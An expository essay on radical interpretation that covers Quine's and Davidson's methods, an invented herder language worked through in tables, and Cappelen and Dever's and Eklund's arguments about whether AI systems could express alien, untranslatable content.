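# Whether an AI could express content that humans cannot interpret

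## How an interpreter works out an unknown language

People who meet an unknown language usually manage to learn it. They watch what its speakers say and in what circumstances, and they look for parts that do the same jobs as parts of their own language, such as names for things, words that describe those things, and a word for "not". Since the 1960s philosophers have studied what interpreters assume about the speakers when they use this method. The question now applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because the calculations a computer program uses to produce sentences may track features of the world for which no human language has a word. Whether people could interpret such a program depends in part on how they interpret each other.

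Suppose a bank's program prints "Lucie is high risk". Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that the English words do not settle whether the program means that Lucie is high risk. It might mean something else, or nothing at all. Ruling that out requires a metasemantics, which is an account of which facts make an expression mean what it does. For a human speaker, those facts might include how she learned the word and how the people around her use it. For a program, it is much less clear what they would be.

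The same two philosophers described Lucie's case in an earlier book, *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). Lucie applies for a mortgage, a program called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550 out of 1000, and the bank turns her down. SmartCredit began as a general-purpose network. Its programmers trained it on millions of old cases until its scores came close to those given by human assessors. Trained on other records, the same network could have estimated people's political affiliation or favourite films, so nothing in its design makes 550 a measure of creditworthiness. The training history is better evidence, but it shows only that the scores agree with the assessors' scores on the old cases. The network may have learned to detect some other property that happened to accompany bad debts in those records.

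### Content and what carries it

The content of a sentence, a thought or an internal state is what it means or represents. Its vehicle is what carries that content, such as a string of words, a map or a pattern of numbers. "It is raining" and the German "Es regnet" are different vehicles with the same content. One vehicle can also have two contents, as the letters "Gift" mean a present to an English reader and poison to a German reader. So English words on the bank's screen may not have the content that an English speaker would give them.

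Expressions also belong to logical categories, based on the job they do in a sentence. In "Rex is barking", "Rex" is a name that refers to one dog, and "is barking" is a predicate, which is true of some things and false of others. "Every" and "some" are quantifiers, which indicate how many things a predicate applies to. "Not", "and" and "or" are connectives, which form new sentences from existing ones.

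The truth conditions of a sentence are how the world must be for the sentence to be true. "Rex is barking" is true if and only if Rex is barking. A statement like this is informative when the quoted sentence is in a language the reader does not know. Some speech has no truth conditions. Cappelen and Dever give the example of "Ouch", which expresses pain but cannot be true or false, unlike "I am in pain", which reports the pain.

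### Quine's translator

In 1960 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine asked what a linguist could learn about a language from only a speaker's surroundings and behaviour, with no dictionary, interpreter or related language. A rabbit runs past, the speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a first guess. According to *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she guesses this because it is what she would have said in his place.

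The linguist has to test her guess by asking questions, because the speaker's unprompted remarks are not enough. Suppose three sentences in the language mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". The speaker volunteers one sentence at a time, so she hears each of them on different occasions and never learns that he would have accepted "Animal" every time he said "Rabbit". She therefore points at another rabbit, says "Gavagai?" and notes whether he agrees, and later she asks the same question about an owl. To do this, she must know which of his replies means yes. If the two replies she keeps hearing are "evet" and "yok", Quine advises her to repeat the speaker's own statements back to him. He will mostly agree with them, so the more common reply probably means yes.

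With yes and no in hand she can find the connectives, and for that she needs no idea of what the sentences are about. A word means "not" if adding it to any short sentence turns the speaker's assent into dissent and his dissent into assent. A word means "and" if he accepts the compound exactly when he accepts each part, and "or" if he rejects the compound exactly when he rejects each part. The test sentences have to be short because people lose track of long ones. By these tests no speaker can turn out to accept something of the form "p and not p". A linguist who thinks she has found a tribe that does so has mistranslated one of the small words. (Quine later came to doubt that assent and dissent settle the meaning of every connective.)

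Words for things are harder to translate. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. If a speaker's word "gavagai" applied to rabbit parts, he would answer yes and no to "Gavagai?" on exactly the same occasions as a speaker whose word applied to rabbits. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist would have to ask whether this gavagai is the same one as that, but she cannot ask until she has translated "same", which she can do only together with the plurals, the articles and the rest of the grammar for talking about things. Quine concluded that no fact settles what "gavagai" refers to. He also noticed that whole sentences of two languages can match even if one language has nothing that works like an English noun, which matters for interpreting stranger speakers.

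### Davidson's procedure

Donald Davidson, Quine's former student, reworked the exercise in his essay "Radical Interpretation" (1973). The title is now the usual name for working out what a speaker means from behaviour and surroundings alone. Quine's linguist produces a manual that pairs foreign sentences with English ones, whereas Davidson's interpreter writes a theory that gives the truth conditions of every sentence in the language. Following a method of the logician Alfred Tarski, she states a finite number of rules for single words and for ways of combining them. From these she derives the truth conditions of whole sentences, including sentences that nobody has yet spoken.

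Her evidence consists of the sentences that a speaker holds true and the circumstances in which he does so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* lays out the reasoning for "Gavagai", which runs roughly as follows:

1. One speaker holds "Gavagai" true on Saturday at noon, and a rabbit is visible to him on Saturday at noon.
2. Any speaker of the language holds "Gavagai" true at a given time if and only if a rabbit is visible to that speaker at that time.
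3. "Gavagai", when a speaker utters it at a given time, is true if and only if a rabbit is visible to that speaker at that time.

Line 2 generalises from many observations like the one in line 1, and further observations could refute it. The step to line 3 is different, because people sometimes hold false sentences true. Which sentences a speaker holds true depends on both what his words mean and what he believes, and the interpreter starts out knowing neither.

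Davidson's solution is the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker reasons more or less logically, responds to the same features of his surroundings as she would, and is mostly right about them. This fixes his beliefs well enough for her to work out what his words mean. She makes these assumptions out of necessity rather than generosity, since in Davidson's view there is nothing to interpret in a creature without a fair degree of consistency.

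Charity allows for mistakes, but it does not always determine where the mistake lies. Davidson's example is a speaker who calls emeralds "blue". The interpreter can decide that he means green by "blue" and is right about emeralds, or that he means blue and is wrong about them. Davidson thought either choice was acceptable, provided the interpreter kept to it. The bank's program presents the same choice. If SmartCredit gives terrible scores to a group of clients who always repay, one can conclude either that it is wrong about credit risk or that its scores never measured credit risk.

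The interpreter works in a definite order, according to *Davidson*, an exposition on The Philosophy Forum. She first applies her own logic to the whole language, looking for names, predicates, connectives, quantifiers and a way to say that one thing is identical with another. She then deals with words whose reference shifts with the context, such as "I", "that" and "now", and leaves the rest of the language until last.

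### Five sentences from a herder

An invented language shows how much each step contributes. An interpreter has recorded five sentences from a herder: "Miro lun", "Na Miro lun", "Ko pek", "Miro lun da ko pek" and "Miro gorv". On four occasions, she puts all five to him as questions. One goat is in view, and each time the herder rests his hand on either a bowl of milk or a lump of coal.

| What the interpreter sees | Miro lun | Na Miro lun | Ko pek | Miro lun da ko pek | Miro gorv |
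|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goat asleep, hand on milk | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Goat asleep, hand on coal | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Goat grazing, hand on milk | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Goat grazing, hand on coal | no | yes | no | no | yes |

She doesn't need the left-hand column for the logical step. The herder always gives opposite answers to "Miro lun" and "Na Miro lun". If "na" has the same effect on other sentences, it means "not". He accepts "Miro lun da ko pek" only on the one occasion when he accepts both "Miro lun" and "Ko pek", so "da" means "and". If it meant "or", he would have rejected the compound only on the last occasion.

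Next she looks inside the simple sentences. She makes up combinations she has never heard, "Miro pek" and "Ko lun", and the herder answers both readily. She also finds that when his hand is on the goat, he answers "Ko lun" the same way as "Miro lun", and "Ko pek" the same way as "Miro pek". She would expect this of two names for one thing, because whatever is true of the thing under one name is true of it under the other. So she records "Miro" and "ko" as words that pick something out, and "lun", "pek" and "gorv" as predicates. She could recognize a word for "everything" by a similar pattern, because the herder would accept "Ven lun" only if he was ready to accept "Ko lun" of each thing in turn. She now knows the form of all five sentences, though not what any of the predicates means.

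She uncovers the left-hand column to interpret the context-dependent words. The answer to "Ko pek" changes with the thing under the herder's hand, so "ko" works like "this". Using the principle of charity, she can then write that a speaker's utterance of "Ko pek" is true if and only if the thing he is touching at that moment is white. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a rule of the same form for the German "Das ist weiss". Her four observations are also consistent with "pek" meaning "is liquid", so she tests it on snow and dark beer. The truth of "Miro lun" also depends on context, in this case the time of day. It most likely means that the goat is asleep, but she could rule out "lying down" by asking about a goat that is lying down with its eyes open.

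That leaves "Miro gorv". The herder accepts it whatever is going on around him, so the interpreter has to rely on how "gorv" connects with sentences she already understands and with what people do. He says "Ko gorv" of his hut and his bowl but denies it of the neighbours' goats, and the neighbours agree with him each time. When he sells the bowl, he stops calling it gorv. "Belongs to the herder's household" fits all of this better than "is holy" does, though she might find evidence against it if she stayed longer.

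Her finished theory has seven rules:

- "Miro" refers to the goat.
- "Ko" refers to whatever the speaker is touching at the time.
- A name with "lun" after it is true if and only if the bearer of the name is asleep at the time.
- A name with "pek" after it is true if and only if the bearer is white at the time.
- A name with "gorv" after it is true if and only if the bearer belongs to the household at the time.
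- "Na" with a sentence after it is true if and only if that sentence is not true.
- Two sentences with "da" between them are true if and only if both of them are true.

From these she can work out the meaning of a sentence she has never heard, "Miro lun da na ko pek". By the rule for "da", it is true if and only if "Miro lun" and "na ko pek" are both true. "Miro lun" is true if and only if the goat is asleep. "Na ko pek" is true if and only if "ko pek" is not true, that is, if the thing under the speaker's hand is not white. The interpreter can therefore check the theory's prediction that the herder would say yes to the new sentence in the circumstances of the second occasion, with the goat asleep and his hand on the coal, and no in those of the other three.

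More than one interpretation still works even if every prediction comes out right. Davidson pointed out that one can take "Rome" to refer to an area a hundred miles south of Rome, provided one also takes "is a city in Italy" to be true of areas a hundred miles south of Italian cities. No sentence changes its truth value, and one could treat "Miro" and "lun" in the same way. Quine took such cases to show that there is no fact about what a word refers to. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson compared them to the choice between Fahrenheit and centigrade, which casts no doubt on the reality of temperature. In 1976 the philosophers Foster and Loar raised a different difficulty. One can add "and 2 + 2 = 4" to the rule for "lun" without making any prediction wrong, yet nobody would think that the herder had been talking about arithmetic. Davidson responded by looking for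 stricter conditions on the theory. If the speaker is sufficiently strange, the interpreter might instead find no interpretation that works.

### Where the interpreter would stall

The mildest trouble would come from a predicate with no counterpart in the interpreter's language. If "gorv" sorted things in a way that no English description could match, however complicated, the interpreter could still complete the logical step as before and know that "gorv" was a predicate. She would get stuck only at the last step, writing its rule. Cappelen and Dever give this as one reason why radical translation can fail: an interpreter might see that a creature was classifying things intelligently but find that none of her own categories matched the creature's.

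Suppose the herder's language had no names and no predicates. The table above could look the same. The interpreter would still find "na" and "da", because those tests use only whole sentences, and she could still note the circumstances in which the herder accepts "Miro lun". But she would get stuck in the logical step when she tried to break the simple sentences into parts. If "lun" does not describe something that "Miro" picks out, she has no reason to expect that "Ko lun" means anything, and no rule for deriving its truth conditions if it does. She would have a phrasebook of simple sentences and two connectives to join them. The sentences might be built on some other principle, but the logical framework that Davidson's interpreter applies cannot represent it. Davidson held that no one understands how any sentence works without understanding predication. The philosopher Matti Eklund, in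 *AI and Alien Languages*, thinks that languages built from other categories are possible, and he sees AI systems as one reason to consider them.

Without sentences that are true or false, the interpreter could not fill in the table, because every entry records whether the herder accepts or rejects something as true. Charity would not help either, since it means assuming that most of what he holds true is true, and he would hold nothing true. Linguists who have thought about extraterrestrial languages start from the same assumption. *Xenosemantic Fieldwork*, a chapter on how one might study such a language, proposes treating meaning as truth-conditional and as built up from the meanings of parts, while staying alert to cases that seem not to fit.

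Cappelen and Dever think a more important obstacle than a missing category is that AI systems may not be the kind of subject radical translation requires. Depending on the version, that subject must have beliefs and desires, act rationally, or know things. They say the systems they had in mind have nothing like desires and only something loosely analogous to beliefs. If they are right, the procedure could fail even on a program that printed ordinary English. They add that people build these systems to serve human desires, which an interpreter might be able to use. Davidson argued more generally that behaviour nobody could interpret gives no reason to count its source as a speaker.

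### Outputs and activations

With a human speaker, the interpreter has only behaviour to work from. Quine deliberately kept his linguist to this evidence because he held that people learn language from one another in public. With an AI system, one might try to interpret both the output and the calculation that produces it. In Cappelen and Dever's story, Lucie's bank tells her that 550 is her credit score, then lets her watch the calculation. About 100,000 numbers describing her pass through ten layers of 128 units each, with about 150,000 weighted connections between them, and the result is 550. Lucie points to 13,483, a number that a unit in the middle calculated, and asks what it means. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself, because only the network as a whole produces a verdict on her. She is not satisfied, and wonders how a mass of meaningless steps can add up to a judgement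 about whether she should get a loan.

Her question also applies to language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a long list of numbers. The network's layers transform these lists one after another, and the numbers they compute are called activations. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chain of thought usually consists of ordinary words, so it counts as output even when the company that runs the model hides it from the user.

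A language model's outputs are closer than its activations to what Quine and Davidson had in mind. Anyone can ask a model whether various sentences are true and build up a table like the herder's from the answers. But the model's "yes" is itself an output, and whether it amounts to assent is the same question that arose about Lucie. Activations can't be tested this way, because nobody can put 13,483 to the network and get a yes or no. However, a researcher with access to the network can read every number in it and change any of them to see what happens to the output, which no field linguist has ever been able to do with a speaker.

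## Three ways an AI's content could differ from ours

An interpreter who could read every number inside a network might still find that it represents something she has no words for. Cappelen and Dever imagine three AI systems that could put her in this position. One looks for causes in large datasets, one draws maps, and one writes English.

Suppose people in a community are dying younger than they used to, and nobody knows why. Researchers give a data-mining program the residents' medical records, along with weather data, crime reports, economic figures, social media posts and GPS records of traffic. The program identifies one factor as the most important, and its examples of that factor are some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor might be a known parasite that thrives in certain weather. It might be an undiscovered disease, which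 would only need a name. Or it might fit none of the categories that people use, so they would not know what sort of thing to look for. Cappelen and Dever stipulate that in this last case no English description matches the factor. The researchers would be like an interpreter who could not translate "gorv". They would know they were dealing with a predicate, because they built the program to sort cases, but they could not define it.

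People have fewer clues for interpreting the map-making program's output, because maps need not contain names, predicates, quantifiers or connectives. Suppose its designers also let it change its methods whenever doing so helps it represent the area better. It might adopt projections that no human cartographer would choose, and then a layout in which distance on the page reflects a mixture of miles, years and political ties. The meaning of each symbol might come to depend on all the others. Eventually, people might not recognise the output as a map.

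The third system is a language model like GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Its sentences look like English, but Cappelen and Dever suggest that, if they mean anything, they might not have truth conditions. They might instead express constraints on probabilities. On some theories, a person who says "It will probably rain" is asking her listener to treat rain as more likely than not, rather than describing anything. Or the sentences might be instructions for updating a record. "Let's call the goat Miro" is neither true nor false, but it changes what the speakers have agreed on, and later sentences depend on that change. "Lucie is high risk" could work in either of these ways. If it updates a record, the record could be of a kind that people don't keep in conversation.

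Cappelen and Dever call content alien if people do not express it in their own languages and perhaps cannot. Eklund distinguishes languages with odd predicates, languages with unfamiliar logical categories, and languages without any true or false sentences. He does not think odd predicates make a language alien.

### Grue

Eklund compares the data-mining program's discovery to "grue", a word the American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented in the 1950s. Goodman's definition uses a date, such as 1 January 2030. A thing is grue if and only if either it is green and somebody examines it before that date, or it is blue and nobody examines it before then. No stone in the table below ever changes colour.

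| Stone | Colour | First examined | Grue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerald | green | 2020 | yes |
| Emerald | green | 2031 | no |
| Sapphire | blue | 2020 | no |
| Sapphire | blue | 2031 | yes |

The word "grue" raises a problem about evidence, which *Goodman’s new riddle of induction* illustrates with a thousand emeralds. People have examined all of them and found them green, so all of them are also grue. They seem to support "All emeralds are grue" as well as they support "All emeralds are green". But an emerald first examined in 2031 should be blue according to the first generalisation and green according to the second. SmartCredit's old records similarly fit generalisations that differ about Lucie.

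The "or" and the date in the definition of "grue" are not good reasons to dismiss it. Goodman also defined "bleen", which applies to things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would find "green" as artificial as we find "grue". She would have to define a green thing as one that is grue and examined before 2030, or bleen and not examined before 2030.

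Eklund thinks some human languages may well have words that would look like "grue" to an English speaker. He also accepts that such a word could be too strange for people to learn in practice. He still doesn't call it alien, because "This emerald is grue" applies a predicate to a stone, just as "This emerald is green" does. Unlike the data-mining program's factor, "grue" has a short English definition, but that is a difference in vocabulary rather than in the structure that interests Eklund.

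Eklund's preferred definition, in *Varieties of Alienness*, is that a language is alien if it has kinds of expressions, or ways of combining them, that no familiar language has. Familiar languages include at least the natural languages of the West and the standard languages of logic. "Structurally alien" is a clearer name, because it leaves "alien content" free for Cappelen and Dever's broader idea. Propositional and predicate logic differ in the way he means. Propositional logic can combine or negate whole sentences, but it represents "Rex is barking" with a single letter. Predicate logic also has names and predicates, so it can represent how "Rex" and "is barking" fit together. A structurally alien language would likewise have some resource that English lacks, though it could be only slightly different from an English one.

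### Sentences without names or predicates

A more extreme language would build all its sentences from unfamiliar parts. Eklund (2024), in *Three Kinds of Alienness*, imagines an explorer who has visited a planet whose people have successful science but no nouns, verbs or adjectives, and nothing that works like a name or a predicate. A few of them learned the explorer's language well enough to know what to say when, but they could not believe that its simple sentences were ever true, because they found it incredible that the world contained objects with properties.

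It is difficult to describe an alien language, and leaving out nouns is not enough to make one. In a short story by Jorge Luis Borges, speakers who have no word for the moon say "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned" when it rises above a river. Eklund points out in *The metaphysics of talking to aliens* that this sentence still depends on a verb, which is a familiar kind of word. Philosophers have also described languages in which a predicate can be a whole sentence, much as "It is raining" means little more than "Raining". By Eklund's definition, these languages are not alien either if they only leave out something that English has. They would be alien only if their one-word sentences were not predicates. The logician Gottlob Frege would have denied that they were predicates, since he thought a predicate cannot state anything until something completes it.

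The philosopher Peter Sullivan, drawing on a remark Frank Ramsey made in 1925, suggests a different possibility, which Eklund calls a flat language. All its expressions belong to one logical category, and a sentence is just a string of them, such as "αβγ". English is not flat, since a string of names like "Socrates Plato" or of adjectives like "mortal senile wise" is not a sentence.

Eklund shows that strings of names or predicates, which are not sentences in English, could easily become sentences. Speakers could agree that putting two names side by side means that they name the same person. "Socrates Plato" would then mean that Socrates is Plato, which is false but familiar. They could also agree that a row of predicates means that something has all those properties, so "mortal senile wise" would mean that something is mortal, senile and wise. In *Alien Structure and Themes From Analytic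 Philosophy*, Eklund adds a language in which a sentence consists of two predicates and is true if the same number of things fall under each. There, "goat hut" would mean that there are as many goats as huts. In each case, a convention about placing words next to each other does what an extra word does in English.

In a flat language, all the parts of a sentence would do the same job. Using the same word twice is not enough to achieve this. "Red red" might mean that redness is red, but then one "red" would refer to a colour and the other would describe it. Eklund tries to describe a flat language using a relation he calls "true with". An English predicate is true of what a name refers to. In the new language, the rule for each expression would specify only what it is true with, and a sentence would be true if its parts were true with each other. One could object that such a sentence still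 means that a relation holds between two things, just as "Socrates Plato" did. Eklund agrees that an English speaker would naturally understand it that way, but he sees no reason to think this must be the best interpretation.

### Coordinates for possible worlds

Another of Eklund's examples, from the philosopher Agustín Rayo, uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. One can represent a sentence's truth conditions as the set of worlds where it is true. In Rayo's language, each sentence is a string of symbols that all belong to one category, and the whole string corresponds to one of these sets. Eklund compares this structure to coordinates. "52 north, 13 east" identifies a spot south of Berlin, but neither half names the spot or is a predicate attached to the other.

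A tiny language can show how this might work. Suppose only two things can vary, whether the herder's goat is asleep and whether it is raining, so there are four possible worlds. Each sentence has two symbols. The first determines which of the two worlds where the goat is asleep belong to the set, and the second does the same for the two worlds where the goat is awake. In either position, "mu" includes both worlds, "di" only the rainy one, "ko" only the dry one, and "ba" neither.

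| Sentence | Asleep, rain | Asleep, dry | Awake, rain | Awake, dry | English sentence true in the same worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mu ba | true | true | false | false | The goat is asleep |
| di di | true | false | true | false | It is raining |
| di ba | true | false | false | false | The goat is asleep and it is raining |
| mu di | true | true | true | false | The goat is asleep or it is raining |
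| ko di | false | true | true | false | The goat is asleep or it is raining, but not both |

"Mu ba" is true whenever the goat is asleep, but neither symbol refers to the goat. To say that the goat is awake, a speaker would reverse the order and say "ba mu". The language has no words for "and", "or" or "not", and a sentence that would need one of them in English is no longer than any other. An interpreter who compared sentences in search of the word for "goat" would never find it. (Whether such strings represent anything is a separate question, since anyone can pair symbols with sets of worlds.)

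### The disguise objection

English has a match for every sentence in the table, which might suggest that the language is an ordinary one that only looks strange. Eklund calls this the disguise objection and presents it as a dilemma in *Varieties of Alienness*. Suppose someone asks him what "αβγ" means. If he explains it in English, she can say that it was a familiar sentence in disguise. If he says that "αβγ" means that αβγ, she can doubt that it means anything.

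An objector can do more than match whole sentences. In the coordinate language, they could translate the first "di" as "the goat is asleep and it is raining", translate the second "di" as "the goat is awake and it is raining", and put "or" between them. "Di di" would then be a long-winded way of saying that it is raining. Under this translation, a language that seemed to have no names or predicates has them throughout.

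However, two sentences can be true in the same worlds without working in the same way. The English "It is raining" does not mention a goat, while the translation of "di di" mentions one twice. One could also argue in reverse, giving the coordinates of "The goat is asleep" and concluding that English is really a coordinate language. If matching truth conditions do not prove that, they also do not prove that the coordinate language really works like English. Eklund allows that familiar languages may be able to match the truth conditions of anything that any language can express, but he thinks structurally alien languages would still be possible.

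Eklund rejects the dilemma as an argument against such languages because one could raise it just as well against a single new kind of expression in an otherwise familiar language. He thinks it shows only how hard it is to prove by example that alien languages are possible. He does accept part of its conclusion. Mahant (2025), in a review of Eklund's book *Alien Structure*, notes that Eklund agrees with his opponents that unusual grammar is not enough to make a language alien.

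Eklund's own argument does little more than ask "why not?" Familiar languages have many kinds of resources, and it would be very surprising if they had every possible kind. He admits that this supports adding new kinds of resources to familiar languages better than it supports languages made entirely of alien parts. To find candidates, he suggests looking at theories that are false of human languages. For example, Frege thought that a predicate refers to something that no name could refer to. If he was wrong about English, he may still have described some other possible language, whose predicates would be slightly alien. Even this example is open to dispute, because the phrase "what this predicate refers to" seems to refer to the very thing that Frege said no name could refer to.

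Eklund describes three possible ways to decide whether a language is only superficially strange. On the most relaxed, surface differences are enough to make a language alien, so "αβγ" is alien simply because of how it looks. The second depends on what propositions, the things sentences express, are. If every simple proposition consists of objects and a property or relation, then no simple sentence of any language can express an alien one. The third depends on how the user of the language thinks. Her language is only superficially strange if she can use "αβ" only by thinking that α stands in some relation to β, but not if her thoughts themselves have the form "αβ". Eklund is unsure whether he finds this last answer attractive, but it would make the inner workings of AI systems directly relevant to the question.

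### Sentences that are neither true nor false

Content without truth conditions need not be very strange. Expressivist philosophers hold that "Murder is wrong" expresses an attitude to murder rather than describing anything. They may be mistaken, but Eklund does not find the possibility bizarre. He thinks it would be much odder if a sentence described the world, as "The goat is asleep" does, and still had no truth conditions.

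The American philosopher David Lewis ruled this out. "Semantics with no treatment of truth conditions is not semantics," he wrote in 1970. He later argued that people use a language by following a convention of trying to say only what is true in it and trusting each other to do the same. Eklund replies that Lewis may be right about every familiar language but not every possible one.

A language that did not use truth as its standard might use provability instead. In English, "An even number of leaves fell in the forest last Tuesday" is true or false even if nobody counted the leaves. In a language where speakers said only what they could prove, neither this sentence nor its denial would meet that standard. An interpreter who heard the speakers refuse to accept the sentence might wrongly conclude that they thought it was false. Eklund expects that if there is one alternative to truth, there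 are many more.

Eklund also considers languages with units larger than sentences. He retells a story by the linguist Andrew Carstairs-McCarthy in which an Earthling explains to a Martian that noun phrases refer to things and that sentences, which contain noun phrases, are true or false. The Martian assumes that sentences must be parts of some bigger unit, with its own way of fitting or failing to fit the world, and so on without end. The Earthling protests that people stop at sentences, because joining sentences only produces more statements that are true or false. Eklund doubts that proofs are the bigger unit the Martian had in mind. Although a proof is sound or unsound, people use proofs to establish that sentences are true.

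### Strange output and ordinary English

The form of an output does not determine its content, as the bank's "Lucie is high risk" showed. Eklund points out that a system whose output looks bizarre might still be expressing something ordinary. For example, a creature could report that a goat is asleep by giving off a smell.

Even a single letter can have the structure of a sentence. In *How to Speak an Alien Language*, Richardson (2026) lets the crossbar of the letter "A" represent Socrates and the upside-down "V" represent being wise. Joined, they represent that Socrates is wise. Richardson uses this example in an argument against Eklund, and concludes that human languages can represent whatever any language can, and that a language is alien if understanding it directly takes mental resources that human languages do not require.

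Maps are a less clear case. The philosopher Michael Rescorla has argued that they do not use predicates, because leaving something off a map is informative. A map shows an area with no blue as having no water, whereas a sentence that does not mention water leaves the matter open. But according to Mahant, Eklund's book treats the differences between maps and sentences as differences of vehicle, so a map may express the same sort of proposition as an English sentence. For example, a church symbol above a blue patch can represent that the church is north of the lake. If that is right, the map-making program would have to do more than invent strange projections to express a different kind of content from ours, because anyone who knew the formula for a new projection could redraw the map in an old one. If distances on the page combined miles, years and political ties, the map would still show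 a relation between places, though a very odd one, which would make it more like "grue" than like "αβγ".

Conversely, a system might produce perfect English with unfamiliar content. Mahant thinks this is a problem for Eklund. If "αβγ" can express an ordinary proposition, the connection between grammar and content must be loose, and nothing obvious prevents aliens from making the same sounds as English speakers but expressing alien propositions with them. A linguist cannot examine a sentence's content the way she examines its grammar. To tell what the sentence expresses, she might have to study the conventions and mental capacities of its users.

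### How an AI learns English

Eklund's reason for thinking that an AI's English might conceal something unusual comes from Dupre's *(What) Can Deep Learning Contribute to Theoretical Linguistics?* (2021). Deep learning trains many-layered networks on large numbers of examples. Dupre contrasts this with Noam Chomsky's view that children learn to speak by relying on inborn structures specific to language. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition study competence, the system of rules behind a speaker's ability. Competence is only one of the things that shape performance, which is what speakers actually say and write.

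"Mikhail wants to read regularly" and "Mikhail seems to read regularly" have the same word order, but linguists have traditionally given them different structures. Mikhail does both the wanting and the reading in the first sentence, but only the reading in the second. English speakers accept "It seems Mikhail reads regularly" but not "It wants Mikhail reads regularly". Some linguists now think that both structures come from the same process. Dupre thinks we could not settle the dispute by checking whether a network treats the sentences alike, because training adjusts a network until it reproduces human performance, and a network could do that with rules quite unlike those of human competence. He points out that engineers learned to build aircraft with rigid wings although birds flap theirs.

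Eklund asks what would follow if Dupre were right. An AI's sentences might have a different structure from the English sentences they resemble, or no linguistic structure of the human kind. They would look familiar but have an alien structure, unlike "mortal senile wise", which looks alien but can mean something familiar. Their structure might be closer to that of Rayo's coordinates, though each sentence would keep its ordinary truth conditions.

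Dupre says it is unclear how plausible this idea is, and that it may be most reasonable to think an AI's sentences mean the same as the corresponding human ones. One argument for the idea assumes that a language's structure depends on how its users think, an assumption he considers shaky. AI output also has a grammar, with different kinds of expressions that can combine in some ways and not in others. And a system with only general learning abilities could still learn English with exactly the structure it has for people. Chomsky's view is controversial, and some of his critics take the success of language models as evidence that learning a language requires no inborn linguistic structures. Models have become far more fluent since Dupre wrote, but fluency is a matter of performance and does not show what structure underlies it.

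Eklund then turns to languages that AI systems might invent. A model that learns English has to reproduce sentences people have already written, but a language it invented would not have to match anything. If AI systems process language as differently as Dupre believes, Eklund sees no reason to assume that their languages would have a human structure. They still might, because systems trained on human text could carry its grammar over into whatever they invented, and names and predicates might be useful to any system that had to keep track of individual objects.

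## Whether an untranslatable output could be recognised as meaningful

Suppose two AI systems exchange long strings of symbols that nobody can translate. An engineer who found the strings might conclude that the systems had invented a language when the strings were only noise, or she might dismiss a real language because she could not translate it.

### Davidson's argument against untranslatable languages

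In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) argued that nobody can make sense of a completely untranslatable language. He was attacking the idea that people in different cultures or scientific periods can have concepts so different that neither group could express the other's beliefs. He pointed out that people who defended this idea had no trouble describing the foreign concepts in their own words. For example, the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf thought that Hopi and English were too different to "be calibrated", yet he explained in English what Hopi sentences meant.

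There is a quick argument for Davidson's conclusion. Any evidence that we cannot interpret some activity is also evidence that the activity is not speech, so we could never have a reason to call it an untranslatable language. Davidson thought this was true but did not want to assume it, because that would simply make translatability part of the definition of a language. His longer argument runs roughly as follows:

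1. If there could be an untranslatable language, there must be some test for being a language that does not depend on translation.
2. The test would be that its sentences either organise the world (or people's experience of it) or fit it.
3. Organising does not provide such a test. One can organise only a collection of separate things, and we would have to pick those things out in familiar ways, so a language that organised them would be very like ours.
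4. Fitting all the possible evidence is the same as being true. An untranslatable language would therefore be one whose sentences were largely true but impossible to translate.
5. We do not understand what it is for the sentences of a language to be true independently of translating them.
6. So there is no test that an untranslatable language could pass, and we cannot make sense of the idea of one.

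Davidson illustrates premise 3 with a closet. A person can organise the shoes and shirts in it, but would be bewildered if asked to organise the closet itself without arranging its contents.

The argument depends mostly on premise 5. Davidson takes it from Tarski, whose method is also the basis for the interpreter's rules for the herder's language. According to Tarski, a theory of truth for a language must produce a statement for every sentence, such as "'Miro lun' is true if and only if the goat is asleep". The words after "if and only if" translate the herder's sentence into English, so an interpreter with no translation could not complete the statement.

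Davidson also connects translation with belief. To assert something, a speaker needs beliefs and intentions as finely distinguished as his words, and it seems unlikely that anyone could work out what he believes and intends without translating what he says. Davidson admits that this line of thought remains obscure until someone explains the connection more fully.

One might try to get around the argument with a chain of translators. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and a Saturnian tells us that he can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. A chatbot might similarly tell the engineer that the strings are a language with no English equivalent. Davidson replies that we would start to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian correctly. But by Davidson's own principle of charity, we should assume the Saturnian is right about most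 things. If our translations of him had worked on every other subject, we would need a special reason to doubt them on this one.

Davidson accepts smaller failures of translation, where one language has a predicate that matches nothing in another, as long as the speakers have enough in common to explain where the translation fails. His argument therefore allows for an untranslatable "gorv" in a language that the interpreter otherwise understands, but not for the last stage of the map-making program, when nobody could translate any of its output.

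### Replies to Davidson

The philosopher Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) with the example of people who have a permanent mental age of nine. They will never understand some things that other adults understand. Likewise, there could be beings whose minds are as far above ours as ours are above those of the people in the example, and they might understand things that we never could. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) explains that Nagel was attacking the view that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of, which he thought Davidson held because of what Davidson had written about truth and translation. In effect, Nagel denies premise 5, because he thinks our general idea of truth can apply to truths that we could never state or understand.

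Edward does not think Nagel has refuted Davidson. Nagel explains why his own view is the natural one, but he never discusses the argument from Tarski that led Davidson away from it. Edward also describes a child who watches a game of chess and cannot see how one player could have forced checkmate in four moves. The players can state the whole explanation in words the child knows, such as "king" and "move", but the child still can't follow it. Superior beings might similarly make statements that we could translate into English but would never understand. Davidson could accept that such beings are possible without giving up any of his premises.

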